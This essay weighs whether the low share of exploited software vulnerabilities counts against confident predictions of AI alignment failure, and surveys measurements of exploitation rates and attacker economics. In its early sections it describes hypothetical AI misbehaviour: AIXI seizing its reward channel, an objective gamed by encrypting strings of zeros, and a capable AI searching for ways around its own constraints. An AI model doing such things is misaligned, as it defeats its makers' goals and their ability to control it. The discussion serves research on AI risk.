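# What software exploitation rates say about flaws in AI alignment

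## The argument from exploitation rates, and the terms it uses

AI alignment is research on making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend and stay within the limits their makers set. Alignment researchers have borrowed heavily from computer security, which protects software against people who would misuse it. Security engineers learn to assume that an attacker will find whatever weakness a system has. Some alignment researchers similarly argue that a sufficiently capable AI system would find any weakness left in its own design, however small, and that the result would be a catastrophe.

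Records of real attacks seem to conflict with that assumption. Public catalogues list hundreds of thousands of software flaws, and the evidence suggests that attackers have used only a few percent of them. If most software flaws never lead to harm, perhaps most flaws in an AI's alignment wouldn't either. The strength of this inference depends on why so few software flaws are used, and on whether an AI would behave at all like the human attackers who chose which ones to use.

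### Terms

A *vulnerability* is a defect in software that could let someone make it do what its owner forbids. The pseudonymous writer lc describes a simple one in *POC || GTFO culture as partial antidote to alignment wordcelism*, an essay on LessWrong, a web forum that hosts much of the debate about AI risk: a server program sets aside 64 bytes of memory for a user's password and never checks that the password fits. (The title is security slang for "show a working demonstration or leave"; POC stands for proof of concept.)

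An *exploit* is a working method or program that uses a vulnerability. In lc's example, it is an 868-byte message that overruns the space for the password, overwrites the address the program returns to when it has finished, and so makes the server run commands hidden in the message. Turning a known vulnerability into an exploit can be difficult. lc's imagined attacker needs eight weeks to do it and discovers during that time that the original idea of the attack was wrong. Anthropic describes a test called ExploitBench, which divides exploit-writing into 16 separate capabilities and uses 41 flaws, all since fixed, in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser.

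A *CVE* is a numbered entry in Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. For example, CVE-2021-44228 is the entry for Log4Shell, a flaw in a widely used logging library that let outsiders run their own code on other people's servers.

A vulnerability counts as *exploited in the wild* once there is evidence that someone used it in a real attack, rather than a test or demonstration. For example, ransomware gangs used Log4Shell against live systems. The *exploitation rate* is the share of published vulnerabilities with such evidence.

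A *base rate* is how often something happens in a class of comparable cases, used as a starting estimate for a new case. If 20 of the last 100 restaurants to open in a city closed within a year, the base rate of closure is 20 percent, and a cautious lender would start from that figure before considering the details of a new restaurant. The *reference class* is the set of cases the rate comes from, here the 100 restaurants. A different reference class, such as only the restaurants on one bad street, can give a very different rate, and base rates provide no automatic rule for choosing between classes. Much of the dispute over exploitation rates is about which reference class to use.

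An *alignment flaw* is any way in which an AI's goals, or the constraints on it, differ from what its makers intended. Constraints are the rules, trained habits and technical barriers meant to limit what the AI does. The central example in Eliezer Yudkowsky's *AI safety mindset* is AIXI, a mathematical design for a general agent by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. AIXI maximizes the number that arrives on a reward channel. Hutter imagined that the makers would control the channel, but his student Nick Hay pointed out that the agent would collect more reward by seizing it. Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the dangers of AI, adds that this is not a malfunction, because AIXI is doing exactly what its formula specifies. So an alignment flaw need not look like a bug in code, which makes the comparison with CVEs less exact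 than it sounds.

### The claim under attack

The claim is that a powerful optimizer will find any flaw in its alignment, even a tiny one, and that nobody can build so complex a system without flaws, so failure is nearly certain. A powerful optimizer here means a system that searches very widely for whatever scores highest on its objective. Yudkowsky draws on security when he writes of adversaries who "will seek out any flaw in our defense" and compares the strain of designing an AI smarter than its designers to the strain of cryptography. *Security Mindset*, a LessWrong post by someone with more than twenty years in software security, argues more bluntly that a system will exhibit any failure mode that its designers did not make it robust against. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) reports that Yudkowsky told the *New York Times* columnist Kevin Roose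 that Roose had a 99.5 percent chance of dying at the hands of AI. That estimate rests on more than one argument, but it depends a good deal on the idea that no flaw stays hidden.

A small flaw in an AI's objective can matter a lot because a strong search can expose it even when a weak one doesn't. Yudkowsky gives an example. The computer scientist Juergen Schmidhuber once suggested that an AI with the goal of compressing its sensory data better would take up science and art, since understanding the world makes data about it easier to compress. Science and art do score better than doing nothing, but the AI would get the highest possible score by building devices that encrypt endless strings of zeros and then reveal the key, which lets it compress a mass of apparently random data to almost nothing. With the same flawed objective, a weak search might well stop at science, while a strong one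 would go on to the encrypted zeros.

He also puts the contrast between security and ordinary engineering in logical form, though he calls it a metaphor. A bridge builder has to find one design *d* that stands up:

∃*d*: *d* stands

A security designer has to find a design that survives every attack *a* the opponent is able to think of:

∃*d* ∀*a*: *a* fails against *d*

The second task is harder to complete and harder to verify, because a thousand failed attacks do not prove that the next one will fail. A cleverer opponent can also think of more attacks to try.

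The argument from exploitation rates is compatible with all of this. Nearly all large programs fail the ∀ test because some attack on them would work. But according to the argument, it doesn't follow that someone will carry out that attack. Most software is insecure, yet most of the time nobody exploits it.

Yudkowsky's claim in *AI safety mindset* is more careful than the one stated above. He concedes that if everything goes right the AI "should not be an adversary" (he calls this a large "if"), and he writes only that superhuman optimization "could possibly" expose a hidden error. He also gives a reason for fearing small flaws that has little to do with attackers. An odd special case that breaks a design may show that the whole design is the wrong one, just as a crash shows that a program is outside its intended bounds. Statistics about how often attackers use known bugs are relevant to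 whether a flaw will be found and used, but not to this other reason. The argument from exploitation rates is aimed at confident predictions that the flaw will be found and used.

### The argument and the main objection

In numbered form the argument is short.

1. Complex software is full of known flaws.
2. Attackers have used only a few of those flaws in real attacks.
3. Alignment flaws resemble software vulnerabilities in the respects that decide whether a flaw gets used.
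4. Therefore most alignment flaws will probably go unexploited, and near-certainty of failure is unwarranted.

The argument uses the same ordinary reasoning that insurers use. If attackers have used *k* of *n* published vulnerabilities, and a new flaw is a typical member of the same class, then the initial estimate of the probability that someone will use it is about *k*/*n*. Particular facts about the new flaw then raise or lower the estimate. For example, knowing that a determined attacker was already probing the system would raise it.

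Measurement can roughly settle the two statements about software, but applying them to AI depends on a judgement that alignment flaws resemble software flaws. The conclusion also moves from a claim about individual flaws, "most flaws go unused", to a claim about a whole system, "failure is not nearly certain". A system may have hundreds of flaws, and one may be enough to make it fail, so the chance of failure can be high even when most flaws go unused.

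The conclusion is also weaker than it may look. It counts against putting the chance of catastrophe at 99.5 percent, but a person could accept all of it and still put the chance at one in three.

The main objection is that the exploitation rate reflects the behavior of human attackers, who have limited time and motive. A superhuman AI, one that outperforms the best humans at nearly every mental task, would have neither limit when it searched for a way around its own constraints.

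Versions of this objection also appear in computer security, with no reference to alignment. Manheim, in *Security Complacency Meets Frontier AI*, describes most of the world's devices as "secure by apathy": nobody attacks the average email server or internet-connected alarm clock because hacking takes effort and richer or easier targets exist. He argues that cheap AI models reduce that effort, so the safety that came from low interest may not last. He is worried about criminals using AI, and says explicitly that this is not the existential risk others have in mind. But the same reasoning applies to alignment, because if a low exploitation rate reflects the effort attacks take, it is weak evidence about an attacker who can carry them out with almost none.

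### Who makes the argument

The argument appears to have no canonical statement. The four steps above are reconstructed from writers who each defend a part of it, and it would be unfair to attribute the whole argument to any of them.

Jeremiah Grossman, a veteran security researcher, makes the security half of the argument in *The AI Vulnerability Surge That Doesn’t Change a Thing* (2026). He says that incident investigators consistently put the share of known CVEs that have ever been exploited at 1 to 2 percent. He rejects the premise that anything hackable will be hacked, which he thinks is peculiar to his own industry. He argues that attackers have never lacked vulnerabilities or exploits, that they use only the few that are profitable, and that AI will not change which ones are profitable. Grossman writes on the blog of Root Evidence, a company whose stated aim is to eliminate the small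 share of vulnerabilities that matter, so his confidence partly reflects a commercial interest. His argument is about attackers who run a business, and he makes no claim about an AI working against its own constraints.

The closest thing to the full argument is a LessWrong post of November 2024, *What can we learn from insecure domains*. It lists cryptocurrency, ordinary personal computers, agents built on language models and the world's nuclear arsenals as systems that are badly insecure by any strict standard. Clever people have a financial incentive to abuse at least some of these systems, yet they "basically work fine". The author treats each as a challenge to what the post calls the fragile world hypothesis, and asks why the world hasn't ended if it is so fragile. Like the full argument, the post moves from a record of unexploited weakness to doubt about predictions of doom. But it gives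 no exploitation rate and doesn't apply one to alignment flaws. The author presents the pattern as a puzzle and asks for the general law behind it.

Replies under the post fill some gaps in its argument and criticize the rest. One commenter says that security is in better shape than people think, that a large class of security bugs never yield a useful exploit, and that people can usually recover from a first mistake. Another objects to the reference class, doubting that any general law covers both banks reversing fraudulent payments and nuclear powers deterring one another, since the cases have nothing in common except that disaster did not follow. A third points out that "fine" is generous, given that scammers took roughly a hundred billion dollars from pandemic relief funds. One participant raises the main objection by asking what would happen to people of ordinary intelligence on an internet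 full of malware written by an AI with an IQ of 1000, and nobody in the discussion has a good answer.

lc's essay gives the argument a different kind of support. Its target is the habit of crediting people who predict disasters. Hardly anyone notices the company that does not suffer a ransomware attack, so vague forecasts of trouble age better than vague forecasts of calm. lc adds that most proposed attacks fail in practice on small technical details, and offers Rowhammer as a case, a technique for corrupting computer memory by reading neighboring rows of it over and over. This is a point about attacks that people *propose*, though, which is a larger and flimsier set than the vulnerabilities in the CVE catalogue. Nor does lc conclude that undemonstrated dangers are unreal. In the essay's own parable the attack that nobody had properly understood does eventually take most of the internet down.

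Many people reject near-certainty without mentioning exploitation. Kraus, reviewing Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), calls Yudkowsky's confidence premature because nobody yet knows how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned system would manage to seize power, or what will happen before such a system exists. The philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog multiplies his own probability estimates for five stages of the scenario (0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8) and arrives at a 2.6 percent chance of extinction from misalignment, which he considers appallingly high. In *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*, the MIRI researcher Max Harms replies that his own pessimism, like Yudkowsky's and Soares's, comes from years of looking for solutions and finding none, and that a non-expert who finished the book equally pessimistic would probably be making an error.

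That reply matters for the base-rate argument because a base rate is a starting point for someone who hasn't examined the particular case, and Harms and his colleagues believe they have. To change their minds, an exploitation rate would have to show that a search like theirs tends to overstate the danger. The CVE figures that compare what defenders feared with what attackers did come closest to showing that.

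Rejecting the resemblance between software and alignment weakens the pessimists' case too. Under the heading *Assurance Requires Formal Proofs, Which Are Provably Impossible*, *Security Mindset* calls alignment "an oblique or orthogonal problem in many ways" and says researchers might solve it before anyone solves software security. If the two problems are that different, both the low exploitation rate and the security engineer's maxim that every flaw gets found are poor evidence about AI.

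## What fraction of known vulnerabilities is exploited

The second step of the argument is that attackers have used only a few of the known flaws. Several groups have tried to measure this fraction, and their estimates range from 0.23 percent to 6.4 percent. All of these are small enough to count as "few", but the highest is nearly 28 times the lowest, so anyone applying one of them to AI needs to know how it was measured.

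### How researchers detect exploitation

Most of the evidence of exploitation comes from sensors. An intrusion detection system compares network traffic with signatures, which are patterns that indicate an attempt to exploit a particular flaw. A honeypot is a machine exposed to the internet to attract attacks. Investigators also report the flaws they find when reconstructing break-ins. Several organizations gather such evidence into catalogues of known exploited vulnerabilities, or KEVs.

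The best-known catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities is compiled by CISA, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, with federal agencies in mind. It listed 287 vulnerabilities when it launched in November 2021 and 1,766 five years later, according to *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (Bonhomme and Dulaunoy, 2026). Private companies such as VulnCheck keep longer lists. VulnCheck sells data about exploits and runs its own vulnerable machines, which it calls canaries, to record attacks.

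The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that someone will try to exploit each CVE within the next 30 days. FIRST, an international association of incident response teams, publishes the estimates daily. *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues, 2023) describes the third version, a machine-learning model that uses 1,477 facts about each CVE, such as its vendor, its age and whether anyone has published code that exploits it. The researchers trained the model on attack records from Fortinet, AlienVault, GreyNoise and the Shadowserver Foundation, which all run large networks of sensors. They counted every recorded attempt, even if it failed or the target did not have the flaw.

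By this generous standard, CISA's list leaves out most exploited vulnerabilities. In December 2022 the sensors recorded attempts to exploit almost 8,000 CVEs, and CISA had listed only 5.9 percent of those CVEs.

EPSS forecasts some attacks better than others. For the same month, Jacobs and colleagues had the model flag 3.5 percent of all published CVEs. Attackers tried to exploit 78.5 percent of the flagged CVEs, and those made up 67.8 percent of all the CVEs they tried to exploit. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (Koscinski, Nelson and colleagues, 2025) examined 600 Microsoft vulnerabilities and found that fewer than 20 percent of those CISA later listed as exploited had ever scored above 50 percent beforehand. These results can both be right because much of any month's activity is renewed attacks on flaws that attackers already use, which are much easier to predict than the first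 attack on a new flaw. For a base rate, the attack records behind EPSS are more useful than its scores.

### The main estimates

Kenna Security, whose software ranked flaws so that companies could fix the worst first, put the share of known vulnerabilities that are exploited at 2.6 percent for 2019. *Vulnerability Abundance* (Leverett and van der Ham-de Vos, 2026) repeats that figure but gives no counts for it.

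The EPSS researchers documented their estimates better. In *Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS)*, which introduced the system, Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues (2019) followed each CVE for twelve months after publication and found attacks on 3.7 percent. Their 2023 paper counted attacks over six and a half years and found them on 6.4 percent of all CVEs then in the catalogue. *A Visual Exploration of Exploitation in the Wild*, by the research firm Cyentia in partnership with FIRST, used a larger set of CVEs and found attacks on about 6 percent, which Cyentia calls "the 6% exploit constant".

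VulnCheck's figures are lower. *VulnCheck Exploit Intelligence Report Separates Real-World Exploitation Activity from Theoretical Vulnerability Risk* (Bettini, 2026) puts the share at "just 1%" for 2025. VulnCheck added 884 entries to its KEV list that year, and 422 of them (47.7 percent) had 2025 CVE numbers. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) divides the number of KEVs that VulnCheck added in a half-year by the number of CVEs published in the same half-year. The ratio was 2.7 percent in late 2023 and 1.4 percent in the first half of 2026.

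The lowest figure comes from Google's Threat Intelligence Group, which saw attacks on one in 431 vulnerabilities disclosed between January and August 2026, according to Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026).

In the newest count, from CIRCL, Bonhomme and Dulaunoy had evidence of exploitation for 3,690 CVEs in an index of 418,263 records as of 3 November 2026.

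| Source | What it covers | Exploited | Out of | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kenna, cited by Leverett and van der Ham-de Vos | 2019 | not given | not given | 2.6% |
| Jacobs and colleagues, 2019 | CVEs from June 2016 to June 2018, first 12 months of each | 921 | 25,159 | 3.7% |
| Jacobs and colleagues, 2023 | All CVEs to the end of 2022, attacks since July 2016 | 12,243 | 192,035 | 6.4% |
| Cyentia | All CVEs at the time of the study | about 14,000 | 237,687 | about 6% |
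| VulnCheck, from Bettini | 2025 CVEs with known exploitation | 422 | more than 40,000 | about 1% |
| VulnCheck, from Garrity | KEVs added and CVEs published, January to June 2026 | 495 | about 35,000 | 1.4% |
| Google, from Help Net Security | CVEs from January to August 2026 | 141 | about 61,000 | 0.23% |
| Bonhomme and Dulaunoy | All CVEs to November 2026 | 3,690 | 418,263 | 0.9% |

The approximate counts are calculated by division from the published rates, except VulnCheck's denominator for 2025, which Bettini doesn't state. Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard of exploitation data, shows about 49,000 CVEs for that year. That would make the rate 0.86 percent, which is consistent with CIO Dive's report that VulnCheck's result was "less than 1%".

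Other figures fall within the same range. *Measuring the Exploitation of Weaknesses in the Wild* (Mell, Bojanova and Galhardo, 2024), a paper led by the US standards agency NIST, quotes 2 percent from another source. Grossman's figure is 1 to 2 percent, but he was describing CVEs that attackers had *ever* used, and that share is several times higher in the EPSS records.

Most of the companies that measure the rate have a commercial interest in it. Kenna, VulnCheck and the commercial partners of Cyentia's study (Tenable, JupiterOne and Nucleus) have sold software or data that helps customers pick out the few flaws that need attention, and a low rate makes such products look more valuable. VulnCheck also benefits from finding exploited flaws that free lists lack. Garrity points out that CISA had listed only 12 of the 61 newly exploited CVEs that VulnCheck's canaries recorded in the first half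 of 2026. So a vendor may want to report both a low exploitation rate and a long list of exploited flaws. FIRST, CISA, CIRCL and the academic papers have less at stake, and their figures deserve more weight. Even so, EPSS depends on commercial sensors, and Mell and colleagues counted eight monitoring companies that supplied its data in March 2024.

### Evidence and time

The EPSS rate of 6.4 percent is about seven times CIRCL's 0.9 percent, though both are cumulative. Leverett and van der Ham-de Vos attribute the differences among published rates mostly to when the studies were done. The number of CVEs grows quickly while the number of exploited ones hardly changes, so later studies report lower percentages.

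That can't explain this gap. The EPSS researchers had counted 12,243 exploited CVEs by the end of 2022, more than three times as many as CIRCL found in 2026. Even if attackers had exploited no more CVEs after 2022, those 12,243 would be 2.9 percent of CIRCL's index.

EPSS counts a CVE as exploited after a single match between network traffic and a signature, while CIRCL relies on reports from KEV catalogues and other public or shared sources. Sensor networks also differ greatly in how many exploited CVEs they detect. Help Net Security's *Credential harvesting goes from fringe activity to major exploitation trend* (2026) reports 694 exploited CVEs in VulnCheck's canary data for the first eleven months of 2026. The EPSS sensors recorded almost 8,000 in one month of 2022.

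Relabeling the entries from one data source can change the measured rate by a third, even when attackers' behavior stays the same. CIRCL's first run, on 28 October 2026, counted 5,620 vulnerabilities with evidence of exploitation. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy then noticed that a program collecting entries from Exploit-DB, a public archive of exploit code, had recorded each entry as an attack, whether or not anyone had used the code. After they corrected the label, 3,574 vulnerabilities remained, and the rate fell from 1.3 percent of the CVE index to just under 0.9 percent.

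VulnCheck's exploitation ratio fell from about 1.8 percent in 2025 to 1.4 percent in the first half of 2026, when both figures include old CVEs whose exploitation came to light during the period. VulnCheck's own figure for 2025 is lower, at 1 percent, because it counts only exploited CVEs that were also new that year.

Evidence can take years to appear. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026), the full edition of Garrity's report, sorts the 495 new KEVs by the time between publication of the CVE and the earliest evidence of an attack:

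- on or before the day of publication: 116
- within the following month: 75
- after one month but within a year: 156
- after one to two years: 56
- after two to four years: 37
- after more than four years: 55

So 148 of the 495, or 30 percent, surfaced more than a year after publication, and a study that stops after twelve months would miss them. The true share missed is probably larger, because the older CVEs in the list come from years when far fewer were published. Cyentia found that 38 percent of current exploitation attempts are against vulnerabilities more than ten years old.

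This problem affects Google's 0.23 percent most. The CVEs in its sample were between a few days and eight months old, so the figure describes early exploitation and will rise. The cumulative rates from EPSS and CIRCL are more relevant to whether anyone will ever use a given flaw.

### Growth in the number of CVEs

An exploitation rate can fall while attackers become more active. If the number of exploited vulnerabilities grows by a fraction *a* and the number of published ones by a fraction *b*, the new rate is the old rate multiplied by

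(1 + *a*) / (1 + *b*)

Between the second half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, the number of known exploited vulnerabilities (KEVs) counted by VulnCheck grew by 10 percent, while the number of CVEs grew by 45 percent. The exploited share therefore fell to 1.10/1.45, or 0.76, of its earlier value, from about 1.8 percent to 1.4 percent, even though the number of exploited flaws rose.

Google's data have the same pattern. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (2026) reports that Google counted about 18 exploited vulnerabilities a month in 2026, up about 70 percent from 10.5 a month the year before. But Google's 127 exploited vulnerabilities for 2025 were 0.26 percent of that year's roughly 49,000 CVEs, slightly more than the 0.23 percent for 2026. ITPro's *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (2026)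 quotes Google's researchers as saying that monthly counts of exploited flaws are so small that one attack campaign, or the timing of a vendor's disclosures, can shift them.

The number of CVEs published rose from 25,068 in all of 2022 to 57,883 in the first eight months of 2026, partly for administrative reasons. Some of the increase comes from more searching, including by AI, but the CVE Program has also allowed more organizations to issue CVE numbers. Many software vendors now routinely file entries for their own products. The Linux kernel developers began issuing numbers in February 2024, and they number almost any bug fix, on the grounds that nearly any kernel bug might affect security. Zero Day Clock therefore shows the counts of CVEs and KEVs side by side without dividing one by the other.

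Zero Day Clock also maintains that the wider numbering raised only the total count of CVEs, not the count of exploited ones. That seems too strong. Three companies that protect WordPress websites greatly expanded the numbering of flaws in plugins for WordPress, which is web publishing software. Garrity finds that the rise in exploited CVEs from 2024 onward closely follows this expansion. Zero Day Clock's own data support him. New KEVs in web publishing software and plugins rose from 6.1 a month in 2021 to 25.8 a month in 2026, while those in operating systems rose only from 6.9 to 7.3. Attackers may well have used WordPress plugins just as heavily before. But a flaw without a CVE number can't appear in a count of exploited CVEs, so numbering more flaws can raise the numerator as well as the denominator.

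Leverett and van der Ham-de Vos wrote a 622-line program, the Vulnerability Factory, that contains 11 vulnerabilities and creates a new module with five more each time it runs. They argue that each vulnerability qualifies for its own CVE number. After *k* runs there are 11 + 5*k* vulnerabilities, and *k* has no upper bound. If someone kept running the program and filing the results, the exploitation rate would approach zero without any computer becoming safer. The program is deliberately artificial, but it shows that the rate depends on how people divide bad code into numbered vulnerabilities, which is a reason not to treat 6 percent, or 1 percent, as a constant.

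### What the counts miss

A signature detects only the attacks it was written to recognize. Jacobs and colleagues noted in 2019 that security firms rarely write separate signatures for individual cases of several common web flaws. One is cross-site scripting, in which an attacker plants code in a page that other people open. A general signature covers the whole class, so an attack it detects does not count toward any particular CVE. Cross-site scripting accounts for 20,797 of the 192,035 CVEs in the 2023 study, or about 11 percent.

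Sensors also sit mostly where organizations' networks connect to the public internet. According to the 2023 paper, they are poorly placed to detect attacks on cars, medical devices and industrial equipment, or attacks that require physical access. Shadowserver's honeypots have recorded attacks on about a quarter of the flaws in the combined KEV catalogue, according to Zero Day Clock. They have recorded attacks on 45 percent of the network-device flaws, 2 percent of the operating-system flaws and none of the flaws in Apple products.

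The total also depends on how many people are looking. Garrity found that the first reports of attacks on the 495 new KEVs of early 2026 came from 79 sources. The top six supplied 267 and the other 73 supplied 228. Since so many sources each contributed a few cases, more observers would probably find more.

Other errors inflate the count. The EPSS records include failed attempts, attempts on machines that never had the flaw, and some harmless probing by researchers. Jacobs and colleagues could not separate this probing from real attacks but believe it is a small part of the total. CIRCL's data include posts from Telegram channels that a language model classified as reports of exploitation, and nobody has measured its accuracy.

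The undercount would have to be very large to overturn the claim that attackers leave most published flaws alone. If attackers had used half of all CVEs, the EPSS sensors would have missed about seven of every eight exploited ones, and CIRCL about 98 of every 100. An undercount that large is hard to believe for internet-facing software, where sensors are plentiful. It is more plausible for phones or factory controllers, but those account for a minority of CVEs.

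Flaws that only attackers know about have no CVE numbers, so they are missing from both the numerator and the denominator. Security people call a flaw a zero-day while the software's maker does not know about it or has had no time to fix it. The RAND Corporation, a US research institute, found that zero-days last 6.9 years on average before becoming public, as Leverett and van der Ham-de Vos report. RAND also found that the median time to build a working exploit was 22 days, so a typical zero-day in private hands could be usable for most of its life.

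Researchers sometimes find out later that attackers exploited a flaw before it was disclosed. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy cite a 2012 study by Leyla Bilge and Tudor Dumitraş, who searched records from 11 million computers and identified 18 such vulnerabilities. The attacks lasted 312 days on average before disclosure, and one lasted 30 months. After disclosure, the volume of attacks grew by a factor of up to 100,000. In VulnCheck's data for early 2026, 116 of the 495 new KEVs, or 23 percent, had evidence of attacks on or before the day the CVE was published.

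Nobody can count the zero-days that stay secret, so their exploitation rate is unknown. It is presumably far above 6 percent, since people who spend weeks turning a private discovery into a working exploit usually intend to use or sell it. There may still be too few secret zero-days to change the overall rate much. Google saw an average of 11 zero-days a month in use during 2026. If it missed ten for each one it saw, the 110 it missed each month would equal about 1.5 percent of the CVEs published each month. But the rate for published flaws is weak evidence about flaws that a capable searcher found first and kept secret, which are closest to the case that worries alignment researchers.

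### How unevenly attackers use flaws

Most exploited flaws get little use. Cyentia found that half of them never appear in more than 2 of every 10,000 organizations, and fewer than 5 percent reach more than one organization in ten. If about 6 percent of CVEs are exploited, fewer than 0.3 percent of all published CVEs become that widespread. In Kenna's older data, only 6 percent of exploited flaws affected more than one organization in 100. Microsoft researchers Tsarfaty and Begam (2026) report the same concentration in *What exploited vulnerabilities have in common*.

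The usual exploitation rate counts a flaw as exploited if anyone attacked it anywhere, so the chance that a particular organization is attacked through a given flaw is much lower than 6 percent. Rare exploitation can still be harmful. A spy agency's break-in at one ministry counts in these statistics as one attacked organization, however much the agency steals.

Exploitation rates also differ widely by vendor and severity. In the 2019 EPSS data, where the overall rate was 3.7 percent, attackers exploited 21.2 percent of the 1,333 flaws in Microsoft products but only 0.8 percent of the 877 in Apple's. The low Apple figure may partly reflect where the sensors are, since Shadowserver's honeypots have recorded no attacks on Apple flaws. Zero Day Clock tracks every CVE for 90 days, and in that time attackers attack 2.7 percent of flaws rated critical and 0.9 percent of those rated one level lower.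 Flaws rated below critical still make up 61 percent of those attacked because there are so many more of them.

Exploitation rates differ most by the availability of exploit code. Attackers exploited 16.5 percent of the 2,212 CVEs with a published demonstration and 37.1 percent of the 283 with an exploit built into a ready-made attack toolkit. Some of that gap may arise because toolkit makers choose flaws that attackers already want. Even so, learning that a CVE had a packaged exploit would have raised a forecaster's estimate of its chance of being exploited from about 4 percent to about 37 percent.

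## Why attackers leave most vulnerabilities unused

The high rate for flaws with packaged exploits suggests that the effort an attack takes has a lot to do with whether anyone carries it out, but effort isn't the only reason flaws go unused. Vulnerabilities with no recorded attack fall roughly into four groups:

1. Nobody could exploit the flaw, because no input reaches the faulty code or because a defense elsewhere in the system reliably stops the attack.
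2. Someone could exploit it, but the work would cost more than it brought in, or would pay less than an easier crime.
3. Few machines have the flaw, because their owners have patched it or because few people ever installed the software.
4. Attackers have exploited it and nobody noticed.

No study appears to have sorted the CVE catalogue this way, and the groups overlap, since rarity often makes software not worth attacking. But existing studies put rough limits on the size of each group. The sizes matter because a different kind of attacker would still ignore some of these flaws but exploit others.

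### Flaws nobody could exploit

Suppose an earlier part of the server program in lc's example discards every message longer than the 64 bytes set aside for the password. The defect remains, and someone reading the code might still report it, but no message from outside can trigger it. A flaw in a library function that a program never calls is also unreachable.

Other defenses, called mitigations, leave the flaw reachable but interfere with the exploit. One is address space layout randomization (ASLR), which puts the parts of a program at different places in memory each time it starts. lc's attacker has to overwrite the return address with the location of the hidden commands, but doesn't know that location under ASLR. Microsoft's Cormac Herley writes in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* that ASLR converts an attack that spreads to millions of machines with little effort into one that takes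 separate effort on each. The attack is still possible but takes more work. Many mitigated flaws therefore belong with those that aren't worth the effort.

Nobody seems to have counted the flaws that are impossible to exploit. *Expected Exploitability* (Suciu, Nelson and colleagues, 2021) explains why this is difficult. A working exploit proves that a flaw is exploitable, but proving that a flaw is not exploitable would require reasoning about every state the program could reach, and nobody knows all those states. Expert estimates are unreliable. CVE-2018-8174, an Internet Explorer flaw that criminals did exploit, received a lower exploitability score than 91 percent of vulnerabilities. Experts' lists of urgent patches at first left out CVE-2017-0144, which the WannaCry and NotPetya worms later used to infect millions of computers.

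The same paper provides a rough upper limit on the share of vulnerabilities that were impossible to exploit. Suciu and colleagues collected ratings from IBM and the security company Tenable that record whether a *functional* exploit exists, meaning one that achieves the flaw's full effect and doesn't just crash the program. By these ratings, 28,009 of the 103,137 vulnerabilities in the study, or about 27 percent, had one. If the ratings are right, the share that couldn't be exploited is at most 73 percent, and it is probably well below that, because the 73 percent includes every flaw that nobody had seriously tried to exploit.

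These ratings also show that many usable flaws apparently go unused. Even at the highest estimate of the exploitation rate, 6.4 percent, about a fifth of all published vulnerabilities had a functional exploit but no recorded attack.

### Flaws not worth the effort

Most internet users neglect basic security precautions, yet in any given year most of them come to no harm. This is surprising if, as security engineers often say, a system is only as strong as its weakest link. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011), by Herley and his colleague Dinei Florêncio, offers an explanation: an attacker who targets millions of people at once has to make a profit across all of them, including those on whom the attack fails. For example, some people use their dog's name as a password, so learning the name would occasionally open a bank account. But finding out the names of a million people's dogs would cost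 far more than those accounts are worth.

Herley starts from a head count. If two billion people use the internet, and there are as many as two million attackers, each attacker has a thousand potential victims. Most users can't be facing a determined opponent who tries everything, because there aren't enough opponents. He then states the condition for an attack motivated by money. If *G* is the gain and *C* the cost, the attack is worthwhile only when

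E[*G*] − *C* > 0

where E[*G*] is the average gain over all attempts, successful or not. The cost includes finding victims and turning access into money as well as breaking in.

Phishing, in which a criminal sends fake messages to trick people into giving up their passwords, costs almost the same for two million recipients as for one million. Herley calls such attacks scalable. Most kinds of attack need separate research or labor for each victim, so reaching twice as many victims costs twice as much, and the attacker has to choose victims carefully.

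Choosing them is harder than it sounds. Let *d* be the fraction of people on whom the attack would succeed and pay, and let *T* be the fraction of attempts that have to pay for the attacker to make a profit. The attacker can't see who the good targets are and has to rely on outward signs, such as occupation or address. If the signs pick out a fraction *tp* of the good targets and a fraction *fp* of everyone else, the attack makes a profit only when

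*tp* / *fp* ≥ *T* / *d*

Suppose that one person in 10,000 is a good target and that the attacker needs one success in 20 attempts. For small *d*, the required ratio is approximately *T*/*d*, which here is 0.05/0.0001, or 500. The signs therefore have to be about 500 times as common among good targets as among other people. Herley puts the same ratio for mammograms, which doctors have refined over decades, at about 14.5. An attacker can usually reach a high ratio by attacking only the most obvious targets, but that misses nearly all the other good targets. In one of Herley's examples, where one person in 100,000 is a good target and the attacker needs one success in ten attempts, the attacker reaches fewer than 1 percent of the good targets.

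Herley's argument is about people and only indirectly about CVEs, but it carries over fairly well. If a vulnerability works only on machines with an unusual configuration, the attacker has the same problem of finding targets, while a vulnerability in a common program that is exposed to the internet and visible to a scanner presents almost no such problem. Herley's earlier paper, *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, adds that anyone who spends effort on each victim needs the valuable victims to be easy to identify and worth much more than average.

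Attackers who break in must also turn that access into money. Banks can reverse most fraudulent transfers, so a thief with stolen bank passwords needs "money mules", people who receive the stolen money and send it on by a route the bank can't reverse. Each mule is good for only one or two transfers, so the supply of mules, rather than passwords, limits how much thieves can steal. Herley also cites a market in which criminals sold access to infected computers for $100 to $180 per thousand, or 10 to 18 cents each. At those prices, a flaw that gives complete control of a home computer is worth very little. However, the figures are old, and Herley mentions ransomware only as one possible strategy. Gangs that can extort a whole company now have much more to gain from a break-in.

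### Exploit kits and the reuse of old exploits

The studies of Luca Allodi and Fabio Massacci are about vulnerabilities specifically. In the first, Allodi and Massacci (2013), in *My Software has a Vulnerability, should I Worry?*, looked at exploit kits, which criminals sell to each other. A kit is a website that checks each visitor's computer for the flaws it can exploit and uses any it finds to install malicious software. The researchers found that more than 90 kits together contained exploits for only 114 CVEs, at a time when the US government's vulnerability database listed 49,599. They then checked which CVEs Symantec, a large antivirus company, had seen in real attacks:

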